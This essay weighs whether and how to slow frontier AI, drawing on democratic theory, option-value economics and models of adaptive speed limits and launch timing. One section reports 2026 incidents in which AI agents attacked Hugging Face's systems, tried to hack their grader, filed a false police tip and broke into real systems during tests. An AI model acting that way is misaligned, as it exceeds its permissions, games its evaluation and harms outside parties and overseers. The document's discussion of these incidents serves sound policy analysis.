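Recent policy illustrates the dilemma, because waiting for evidence was reasonable for a fallibilist but used up time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not say what form they would take. It feared that detailed laws would burden companies and miss the real dangers. It therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, which were meant to provide information for stricter laws later. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules and that policymakers' early efforts were at least a year behind the technology.

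### Scheuerman on democracy and speed

The debate step of the cycle takes place mainly in elections, parliaments and courts, and the political theorist William Scheuerman examines how well they cope with speed in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*. He distinguishes three kinds of acceleration: technical processes run faster and new inventions replace old ones sooner; jobs and organisations change within one generation rather than between generations; and everyday life moves more quickly. These changes create problems for written constitutions, which are meant to set rules for a long and unknown future, because the rules go out of date sooner when society changes faster. Scheuerman argues that speed then favours less democratic ways of adapting the rules, with less public participation and debate.

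His later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), applies the point to the separation of powers. Executives can act quickly, while legislatures and courts are deliberately slow, so a faster society tends to shift power towards the executive. *The challenge of instant democracy*, published in Social Europe, quotes Scheuerman describing the liberal democracy of past decades as "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time".

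Popper pointed out that voters judge a government by results they have lived with. Americans elect their House of Representatives every two years, and at the pace in the illustration, six generations of models would arrive between elections. A voter judging how Congress had handled the first would have to remember it after five more had arrived. Slowing AI would make it easier for voters to connect a decision to its result.

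Scheuerman's account also gives some support to the case against slowing AI. The acceleration he describes has gone on for more than 150 years, through railways, telegraphs and computers, and democracy spread widely in the same period. He seeks a remedy in new ways of organising democratic institutions and does not ask inventors to wait. A legislature could, for example, set up standing bodies to check AI companies every week, while taking more time itself to decide what those bodies may do. This would help society find and correct mistakes sooner without the public losing its say, provided that the legislature kept watch over those bodies.

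### How quickly people responded in 2026

Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents acted on outside systems without permission, give real lengths for some of these steps.

The shortest times come from OpenAI. In the September incident that led to its second halt, detection took minutes, stopping the agent took hours, and the repair took 11 days. In Wiener's terms, the operator had the information but lacked a working switch.

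In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. It was a small action on an ordinary website, and nobody noticed it at first. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). About three months after the false tip, Anthropic reported a wider set of unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

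The public steps took longer. In the summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program that graded them, as Amodei describes in his September essay. METR published an investigation on 26 August. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters (December 2026), Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as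 early as that month. In the United States, the broad AI bill that Senate Democrats are preparing will have to wait for the new Congress in January.

A company can sometimes repair a fault in days, while regulators need several months to begin a formal inquiry and lawmakers need longer still. A 14-day wait would cover a repair like OpenAI's, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly cover Anthropic's delay over the police tip, but neither would leave time for a public decision. A wait that starts when training ends would have come too late for the September incident, which happened in a training environment. Rules for training and internal testing would have been more relevant to that incident.

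These incidents support finding and fixing faults faster at least as well as they support slowing frontier AI. A shutdown system that worked would have stopped OpenAI's agent sooner, and better logs would have exposed the false tip in July. Neither company needed the whole industry to slow down to make these repairs. The argument for slowing depends on what a similar fault would do in a more capable model. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast by the head of one of the companies concerned. If he is right, the danger could arrive by some point between March and September 2027, and a law that Congress first takes up in January might come into force too late. He also treats the small failures of 2026 as useful warnings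 of larger ones, but some errors may give no warning.

### Does slow adoption already provide the time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption already limits how fast AI can change society. New methods can produce better models suddenly, but the effects on society depend on building products from them and on people and organisations adopting those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these later stages to take decades.

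Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. AI seemed to be following the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators careful.

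If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the illustration should use the time between an institution's adoptions of new systems, not the time between developers' releases. A hospital that changes its systems every five years doesn't face a new generation every four months. With a 12-month correction cycle, it would go through one-fifth of a generation per cycle and have plenty of time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's effects, because both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment.

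The argument is convincing for hospitals and courts but weaker for software. Amodei noted in June that AI could hardly program four years earlier and was now producing most of the big AI companies' code. The figures for working hours are also more than two years old. And the need to satisfy regulators and retrain staff doesn't slow everyone equally. A criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network has to do neither, while the company may need months to repair its systems.

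Slow adoption hardly limits harms that arise during development. OpenAI's agents were still inside the company when they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were still inside Anthropic when they broke into outside systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system connected to the internet is in effect already deployed, and that the remedy is ordinary security. OpenAI's fix fits this reply, since the company took its training environments offline and kept its models as capable as before. But containment failed at more than one company in the same few months, and a failure does more harm when the model is more capable.

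The law may leave the same gap. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the European Union's AI Act covers the companies' tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is also a weak brake when a developer uses its own model for research. Before relying on an AI system, a hospital has to buy it, test it, train staff and satisfy a regulator. An AI company can use a new model to help develop its successor the day training ends, and its staff already know how to use it. The waiting periods that Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose would apply at this point and impose on AI companies some of the delay that hospitals already face.

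## When does waiting teach more than using a technology?

A waiting period helps people correct mistakes only if they learn something during it. They can learn about a technology by doing, which means using it or building it at a larger scale and seeing what happens. They can also learn by waiting, which means keeping the scale fixed while researchers run tests or slow side effects appear.

Using an AI system is sometimes the only way to discover its failures, but not always. The sepsis tool's failures came to light only when hospitals used it, and another year of testing by its developer might never have revealed them. OpenAI, however, learned without any customer use that its agents would attack outside systems.

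### Option value

Economists worked out the basic trade-off for nature conservation. Suppose a government can keep a forest or clear it for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but it doesn't know what the forest is worth, and it can't bring the forest back. If it keeps the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, but if it clears the land now, it can never act on anything it learns later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open while learning option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year.

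In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) expresses it as a difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for expected value, the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term, the government learns the truth and then picks the better course. In the second, it has to pick one course based only on the averages. Knowing more can't make the best choice worse, so option value is never negative.

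The value of waiting can be zero, however. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds in *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that delay sometimes does damage of its own, as when governments wait for better climate science while the planet keeps warming.

### A two-period example

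Suppose a new technology has a 70% chance of being good. Used at full scale, it yields 10 in each of two periods if it is good and −30 in each if it is bad. Nobody can scale it back once it has spread.

If society adopts the technology at full scale now, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 per period, or −4 over both periods.

If society waits one period and learns the truth just by waiting, it gains nothing in the first period and then scales up only if the technology is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it learns nothing by waiting, the odds are as poor in the second period as in the first, so it never adopts the technology and gets 0.

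Society could also run a trial at 10% of full scale. Suppose the trial reveals whether the technology is good or bad. In the first period, the trial loses 0.2 on average, a tenth of the loss at full scale. In the second period, society scales up if the technology is good, which adds 7 on average. If it is bad, the 10% already in place stays and loses 3, which subtracts 0.9 on average. The total is 7 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 5.9.

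| Choice in the first period | 70% chance it is good | 90% chance it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale now | −4 | 12 |
| Wait, and time reveals the truth | 7 | 9 |
| Wait, and time reveals nothing | 0 | 6 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth | 5.9 | 9.3 |

If the technology has a 90% chance of being good, adopting it at full scale now is the best choice. Waiting still has an option value of 3, the difference between 9 and 6, but it gives up an expected 6 in the first period. Full scale becomes better than holding back when the odds that the technology is good pass six to one, or about 86%. Below that, a society that can learn from time or from a small trial should hold back. The trial is worth running even if the technology is probably bad, as long as the chance that it is good exceeds about 35%.

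The best choice depends on how people learn, how likely the technology is to be good, and whether society can withdraw it later. If society could withdraw it after the first period, using it at full scale now would be worth 5 instead of −4 at the 70% odds, because the bad outcome would last for only one period.

The answer also depends on whether a small trial does only small harm. If the bad outcome caused a loss of 300 a period instead of 30, the same 10% trial would be worth −10.3, while waiting for the truth to emerge over time would still be worth 7. Limiting the number of users might also not limit the harm from a trial of a frontier model. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice does a tenth of the harm if it has a tenth of the users, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment can do harm without any users.

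### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and people learn only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming, by the same amount whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has.

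In their worked cases, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance only to about 8%. The chance falls slowly because a disaster could still be coming after years without one.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. They assume that half of the adopting sectors would be unable to switch back and that the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

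Society should be slower to adopt a better technology when the potential damage is large, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. And when most of the gains lie far in the future, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of the total. Where the damage would be smaller than the sector's gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

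A company may also have reasons to wait other than avoiding harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares deploying a system now with running a pilot or doing nothing yet. When a firm expects faster progress, full deployment today can become less attractive, because next year's system will be better and the firm would have to pay again to install it. The effect reverses if a firm that deploys now gets most of the later improvements, or if its staff learn a great deal by running the system.

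Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too fast, because each firm bears only part of the damage it risks. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt the technology first. A tax on use could correct this if the government could set a different rate for each sector. A simpler rule would keep the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it had a long enough safety record.

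The case for slowing down depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about a technology over time whether or not they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread, but they also say that early adoption might help people learn, and they leave that possibility for later work. Even so, a year of use without accidents is weak evidence of safety if the danger comes only with a more capable model. NASA likewise drew too much comfort from safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

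The model also takes the technology's rate of improvement as given. It supports staging AI's spread through the economy, for example by having hospitals and power grids adopt it after advertising agencies. It does not show whether anyone should slow the frontier itself, because the planner in the model cannot do that.

### Learning that comes from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes the assumption about learning in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) and gets a different answer. His model also has two periods, but the chance that a harm is discovered in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. If nobody adopts it, the regulator learns nothing and faces the same decision later with the same odds.

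Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption is then worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage if the technology is harmful, μ is the chance that it is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result now. The rest is the gain from continuing in the second period only if no harm has appeared.

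The two-period example fits this formula with b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 1. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning by doing, it should adopt at full scale up to a 40% chance. Between 25% and 40%, the regulator accepts an expected loss now to learn whether the technology is harmful.

The same assumption undermines a small trial. At 10% of full scale, a harmful technology has only a 10% chance of being revealed as harmful. If nothing goes wrong, the estimated chance of harm falls from 30% to about 28%, which is still too high to justify expanding, so the trial loses money and provides almost no information. Whether a trial is worth running therefore depends on whether use by a tenth of people can reveal the effects of use by everyone. A few schools are probably enough to show that pupils hand in essays written by AI, but they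 won't show what happens to the job market when every school leaver writes that way. Gans makes a similar point about laboratories, which can measure a system's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour in response to one another.

When society can't reverse adoption, his results are more mixed. The table compares each case with that of a planner who cannot learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

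| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The optimist adopts more slowly because bad news may come after it is too late to withdraw. The pessimist adopts a little in order to learn, unless the outlook is too bleak. In the example, a 30% chance of harm is bleak enough that the best choice is to adopt nothing if adoption is irreversible. If society could reverse the decision, it would do best to adopt everywhere at once.

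According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the article, this kind of learning means that "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had long made a similar argument about risk in general. Gans drew a more moderate conclusion. His opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) called for more small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a policy along these lines in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator would first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

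The harms Gans considers are lost jobs, misinformation and weaker computer security, which he compares to the effects of the internet. He doesn't try to cover a catastrophe that would leave no one able to keep learning. He also assumes a single policymaker for the whole world, but notes that real governments can learn from one another's experience. Each therefore has some reason to let another country go first, and if many wait, the world learns less than it should.

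### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A model by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo includes both kinds of learning. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), included only learning by doing. In that paper, a firm develops a risky technology and learns about the risks, but the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how quickly it learns.

They found that taxes on research can fail badly in this situation because of what they call weak optimism. As long as no disaster happens, the firm grows slightly more confident at each step. That is enough for it to continue, even though the regulator, who cares more about the possible harm, would stop if it held the same belief. Development can continue far past the point where society would want it to stop. A fixed cap on development prevents this, and the regulator can move the cap as it learns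 more.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds learning by waiting. In its model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale the technology, and scaling up and waiting each provide information that the other doesn't. Waiting can also change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale, as when a side effect that takes time to appear explains an odd result from an early test.

An adaptive speed limit, in their definition, is a cap on the technology's level in each period that depends on what the regulator knows. The cap can never fall, because scaling is irreversible in the model. The firm pays no tax below the cap, where it may go as slowly as it likes, and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

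In the two-period example, suppose that only a trial reveals whether the technology is good and that the regulator sees the result. At 70% odds, the cap is 10% in the first period, then rises to 100% if the technology is good and stays at 10% if it is bad. At 90% odds, the cap is 100% from the start, so there is no limit. A pause is a special case in which the cap stays constant for a while.

The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, or exactly how much more the firm cares about gains than about harms. Theorem 1 proves that, across all these possibilities, no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits has a better worst case for society than the adaptive speed limit. Under this limit, society always does at least as well on average as if the regulator had steered the technology itself.

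The intuition is that the firm is more eager than society to move quickly. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging, which should discourage society even more. If the firm wants to go faster, the cap stops it. The regulator can therefore let the firm choose any speed below the cap and benefit from the firm's private information without having to collect it, which partly answers Hayek.

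Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever the firm has done so far, no replacement would do at least as well for the regulator in every case and better in some. Many rules fail this test. A firm might deliberately slow down or speed up to influence the next rule, new information might rule out the cases that justified the old one, or the regulator might lose interest in carrying out its plan once the technology has advanced. By Theorem 2, when the technology comes in a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

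If a rule works only when the authorities bind themselves in advance, they can't correct it without undermining it. This rule should appeal to a Popperian because it still works if they reconsider it at every step. Amodei's waiting period would come close to such a rule if the agency could shorten the wait as well as extend it.

### What a month of waiting buys

Besides bringing information, waiting can give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow a harmful technology to become safe over time. They show that their theorems still hold, but they don't estimate how quickly this might happen.

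The economist Li Gan attempts some numbers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In this model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and safety knowledge makes every later model less dangerous. The value of pausing for a month is

value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the protective knowledge gained in the month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds danger.

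Li Gan applies this to an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. Gan starts from a 75% risk of catastrophe over that period, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. A one-month pause at the start would cut the risk to about 72%. A 12-month pause that moved all the compute used for building capabilities into safety research would cut it to 15%. By about month 16, a pause would do more harm than good, because the existing model would already be dangerous and little development would remain to make safer.

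Pausing later can reduce risk more than pausing immediately. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for the 12-month pause is about halfway through. This is a formal version of Amodei's argument that studying the weak models of 2023 would have taught little. But the later pause cuts the risk by only 3 percentage points more than the immediate one (48 versus 45).

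All these figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. They mainly show what someone who wants a pause has to believe about the research done during it.

### Which assumptions would a fallibilist dispute?

The proofs about speed limits assume that the regulator acts for society, that nobody can reverse scaling, and that there is only one firm. A fallibilist would question all three assumptions.

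Koh and Sanguanmoo defend the assumption of irreversibility by pointing out that once people have learned to build bombs, they will always know how. The assumption fits knowledge and published model weights, but it fits less well for a model that its developer can still withdraw. A fallibilist would want to check the assumption for each technology, since a cap designed for an irreversible technology is too strict for one that people can withdraw. The assumption also limits trial and error, because in the basic model society can stop a mistake from growing but can never undo it.

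The assumption of a single firm is false for AI, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much that matters. In its model, two firms advance a technology that may cause a disaster, and once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time. Faster detection doesn't always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Unlike a speed limit for one firm, a speed limit for several runs into these problems and needs someone to watch them all closely.

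A fallibilist might add that rival firms are useful because they try different things and people can compare the results, which isn't possible with only one firm.

The assumption about the regulator is the hardest to accept, even leaving aside the regulator's motives. In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and the regulator knows what each outcome would be worth to society and is uncertain only about which is true. In reality, people disagree about whether an AI that replaces clerks is a good outcome, and they discover kinds of benefit and harm that nobody had anticipated. A regulator may therefore base a limit on a mistaken idea of harm, and the limit may prevent the trials that would have corrected that idea. A fallibilist could still support a speed limit, but would want other people to be able to challenge what the regulator counts as harm as well as its estimates.

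Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think that the 2023 call for a six-month pause "seems premature" in hindsight, since more powerful models had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins. Their evidence came from the scaling that the pause would have stopped. A six-month pause would have left them with slightly less evidence, and a pause with no end date could have left them with almost none.

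## Why do defenders of open-ended innovation see a slowdown as harmful?

Defenders of open-ended innovation reject the premise that someone should choose how fast a technology advances, which Koh and Sanguanmoo take for granted when they ask how to choose well. The defenders make three claims that people often treat as one: a slowdown deprives people of the benefits of AI, it deprives them of knowledge, and limits tend to outlast the reasons for them. Someone can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

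### Dynamists and stasists

The journalist Virginia Postrel, in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), divided people by their attitude to a future that nobody controls. Dynamists welcome open-ended experiment and competition, while stasists want someone to hold change back or direct it by a plan. She opens with a 1995 episode of the American debate show *Crossfire*. The producers had put Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against new technology, on the left, opposite the conservative host Pat Buchanan, but the two agreed that the high-tech economy was destroying jobs and that the government should do something about it.

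Postrel's stasists include reactionaries and technocrats. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore a real or imagined past. Technocrats value control. They like the future, she writes, "but only if someone is in charge". Her example is the Nixon administration's 1974 plan to ration petrol, which would have allowed some drivers 41 gallons a month and those in cities with good public transport 33. Reactionaries often borrow technocratic methods, such as insisting on detailed standards, according to a note on her book *The Future and Its Enemies* on Jason Crawford's website, The Roots of Progress.

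Few of the people who want to pace AI are reactionaries in this sense. Amodei, for example, expects AI to transform medicine and the economy. They look more like technocrats, who Postrel writes want "rules that will control outcomes" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2021). A safety gate fits that description fairly well, because assessors have to decide which outcomes are acceptable. A speed limit, which doesn't specify where AI should end up, fits it less well.

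Dynamists want rules too. Postrel lists five features of good ones in Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, an article that covers the same ground as the book:

- They let people act on their own knowledge. The designers of Habitat, an online world of the 1980s, spent weeks building a treasure hunt that one player finished in less than a day. Games that the players invented suited them better.
- They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or dolls, and the crane driver doesn't need to know which.
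- They allow lasting, enforceable commitments. In Peru, a skilled button maker and a good salesman might never go into business together, because neither could hold the other to a deal.
- They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Nobody may shut out rivals, or run experiments while someone else suffers the effects of failure.
- They leave room for people to set up narrower, competing rules of their own. McDonald's can insist on identical menus because customers can eat elsewhere.

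Postrel wrote all this long before anyone proposed pacing AI. More recently, in a podcast summarised in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45* (2025), she argued for bottom-up rather than top-down innovation. When she wrote about AI in her newsletter in February 2026, she discussed scammers who use it to email authors. Other people have applied her categories to AI policy. Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), for example, uses them to criticise some safety proposals.

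### The benefits lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and many dynamists expect advanced AI to prevent a large share of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) explores what this implies by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die before then.

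Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence worked as hoped, he supposes, it would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

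The more practical decision is when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk each year, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. Under Bostrom's assumptions, society should keep waiting as long as

λP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

P is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and λ is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance. A person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). The left side is the risk that another year of safety work removes. The right side is roughly the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded.

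If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, while the harm from the delay is equivalent to adding a little over 1 point. The benefit shrinks as the risk falls, and after about nine years, when the risk is 19%, waiting longer does more harm than good. The table gives Bostrom's recommended waits for other cases.

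| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, and Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight would shorten the waits further. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach would support a safety gate just before release, but it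 counts against a cap on compute years earlier.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. If the survival of future generations matters too, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a much longer wait. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not argue this narrow view is correct. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

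Some of the results are also sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, the recommendation changes from launching now to never launching if people value each future year 3% less than the one before it. The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 1 in 130 people a year. With the real figure and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the same rule would have society wait until the risk was about 6% instead of 19%, although the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

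The pacing proposals would cause fairly short delays by these standards. On Lifland's estimates, even a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would set AI back by no more than about five months. If that postponed life-saving medicine by five months, and the medicine would have saved everyone, about 26 million people would die in the gap, or roughly 0.3% of the world's population. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.3 percentage points. A dynamist who thinks the risk is close to zero will say the delay couldn't lower it that much. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, and expects safety work to cut it by a tenth a year, should accept a delay longer than five months even by Bostrom's table.

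Some of AI's benefits don't require stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and firms have hardly begun to use the models that already exist, and Larsen and Dean's plan would give customers more compute while frontier development slowed. A slowdown that doesn't restrict the use of existing models would mainly delay the benefits that do require stronger ones. Those benefits could still be large if curing Alzheimer's disease is among them.

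Some AI enthusiasts deny that pacing causes any delay. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) adapts a soldiers' maxim: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This is true if haste leads to stoppages that last longer than the time it saves. For instance, five 14-day waits delay a company by at most 70 days. If they also reduce the chance of a two-year government moratorium by 10 percentage points, they save 73 days on average, slightly more than they take.

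OpenAI's two halts show that such stoppages happen, although a wait that starts after training would have come too late to prevent the second. A dynamist can also argue the reverse, that a company makes a moratorium easier to pass by accepting the principle of a speed limit. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway as incidents accumulate, and warns that they will adopt a flawed design if they have no workable one. If he is right, dynamists have a practical reason to help design a limit, even though they would prefer not to have one.

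### The knowledge lost to delay

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the policy of trying nothing until someone has shown that it is safe. He pointed out that people couldn't do anything if they had to know how every trial would turn out. The policy also leaves in place dangers that new things might have reduced. In the earlier *Risk and Culture*, he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas wrote that suppressing a risk in one place "often merely moves it to another". Thierer, a policy analyst who has written widely against restricting new technology, often quotes these passages and applies them to AI.

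Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his description of anticipation as control "by a central mind". The human body was one of his examples of resilience, as a 1988 review for the Cato Institute notes. The immune system can respond to viruses it has never encountered. A resilient society similarly keeps general resources such as money, skill and spare capacity, and uses them on whatever goes wrong. Wildavsky therefore thought that wealth protects health. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, he wanted every safety rule, at a minimum, to save more people than it kills by making them poorer.

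The 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause came close to demanding trial without error, since it said developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. The science writer Ronald Bailey (2023) replied in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that this required nearly perfect foresight, and he listed failed predictions of doom, including Paul Ehrlich's warning that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. He praised OpenAI for releasing weaker systems and learning from them, and quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who saw no point in designing controls before anyone knew how future AIs would fail. People have since learned some of the ways AI systems fail, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose caution Bailey contrasted with a pause, now wants a strong safety case before training begins.

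The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, makes the most general version of the claim about knowledge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that problems are inevitable but soluble, and that all evils come from not knowing enough. In his view, no society can stay safe without creating new knowledge, because something it hasn't foreseen will eventually threaten it. He argues that most societies in history were static. They suppressed change by teaching people not to question inherited ideas, and they suffered and often perished because this kept them from creating the knowledge they needed. By this reasoning, a society that slows its research to avoid new dangers is more exposed to the dangers it already faces, such as the next pandemic.

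Crawford likewise treats safety as a product of progress, which people achieve through invention, testing and better institutions. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, when cars had been common for decades. Introducing it earlier would have saved many lives, which faster progress on engines alone would not have done. If safety comes from progress, then the kind of progress matters as well as its speed. A follower of Crawford could therefore like the extra compute for safety research in Larsen and Dean's plan but dislike the cap on capability research.

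Thierer attacked the 2026 proposals in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026). He treats the debate over alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals, as a repeat of the old dispute over central planning. He argues that experts cannot solve alignment like an equation, and that those who think they can show what Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture called the "pretence of knowledge" and will end up demanding control over other people's choices. Thierer had also opposed the 2023 pause in *On Pausing AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2023), where he called for decentralised, flexible governance instead.

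Thierer groups together and criticises several very different ideas, including moratoria under global treaties, government kill switches, nationalisation, and licences like those for new drugs. His argument works best against proposals that rely on experts to recognise a safe model. Westover, who favours slowing down, makes nearly the same objection to safety gates. Many people share Thierer's premise about ignorance but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They want to pace AI because nobody, including the developers, knows how to make it safe. A plain waiting period needs much less expert knowledge than a gate, though someone still has to choose its length.

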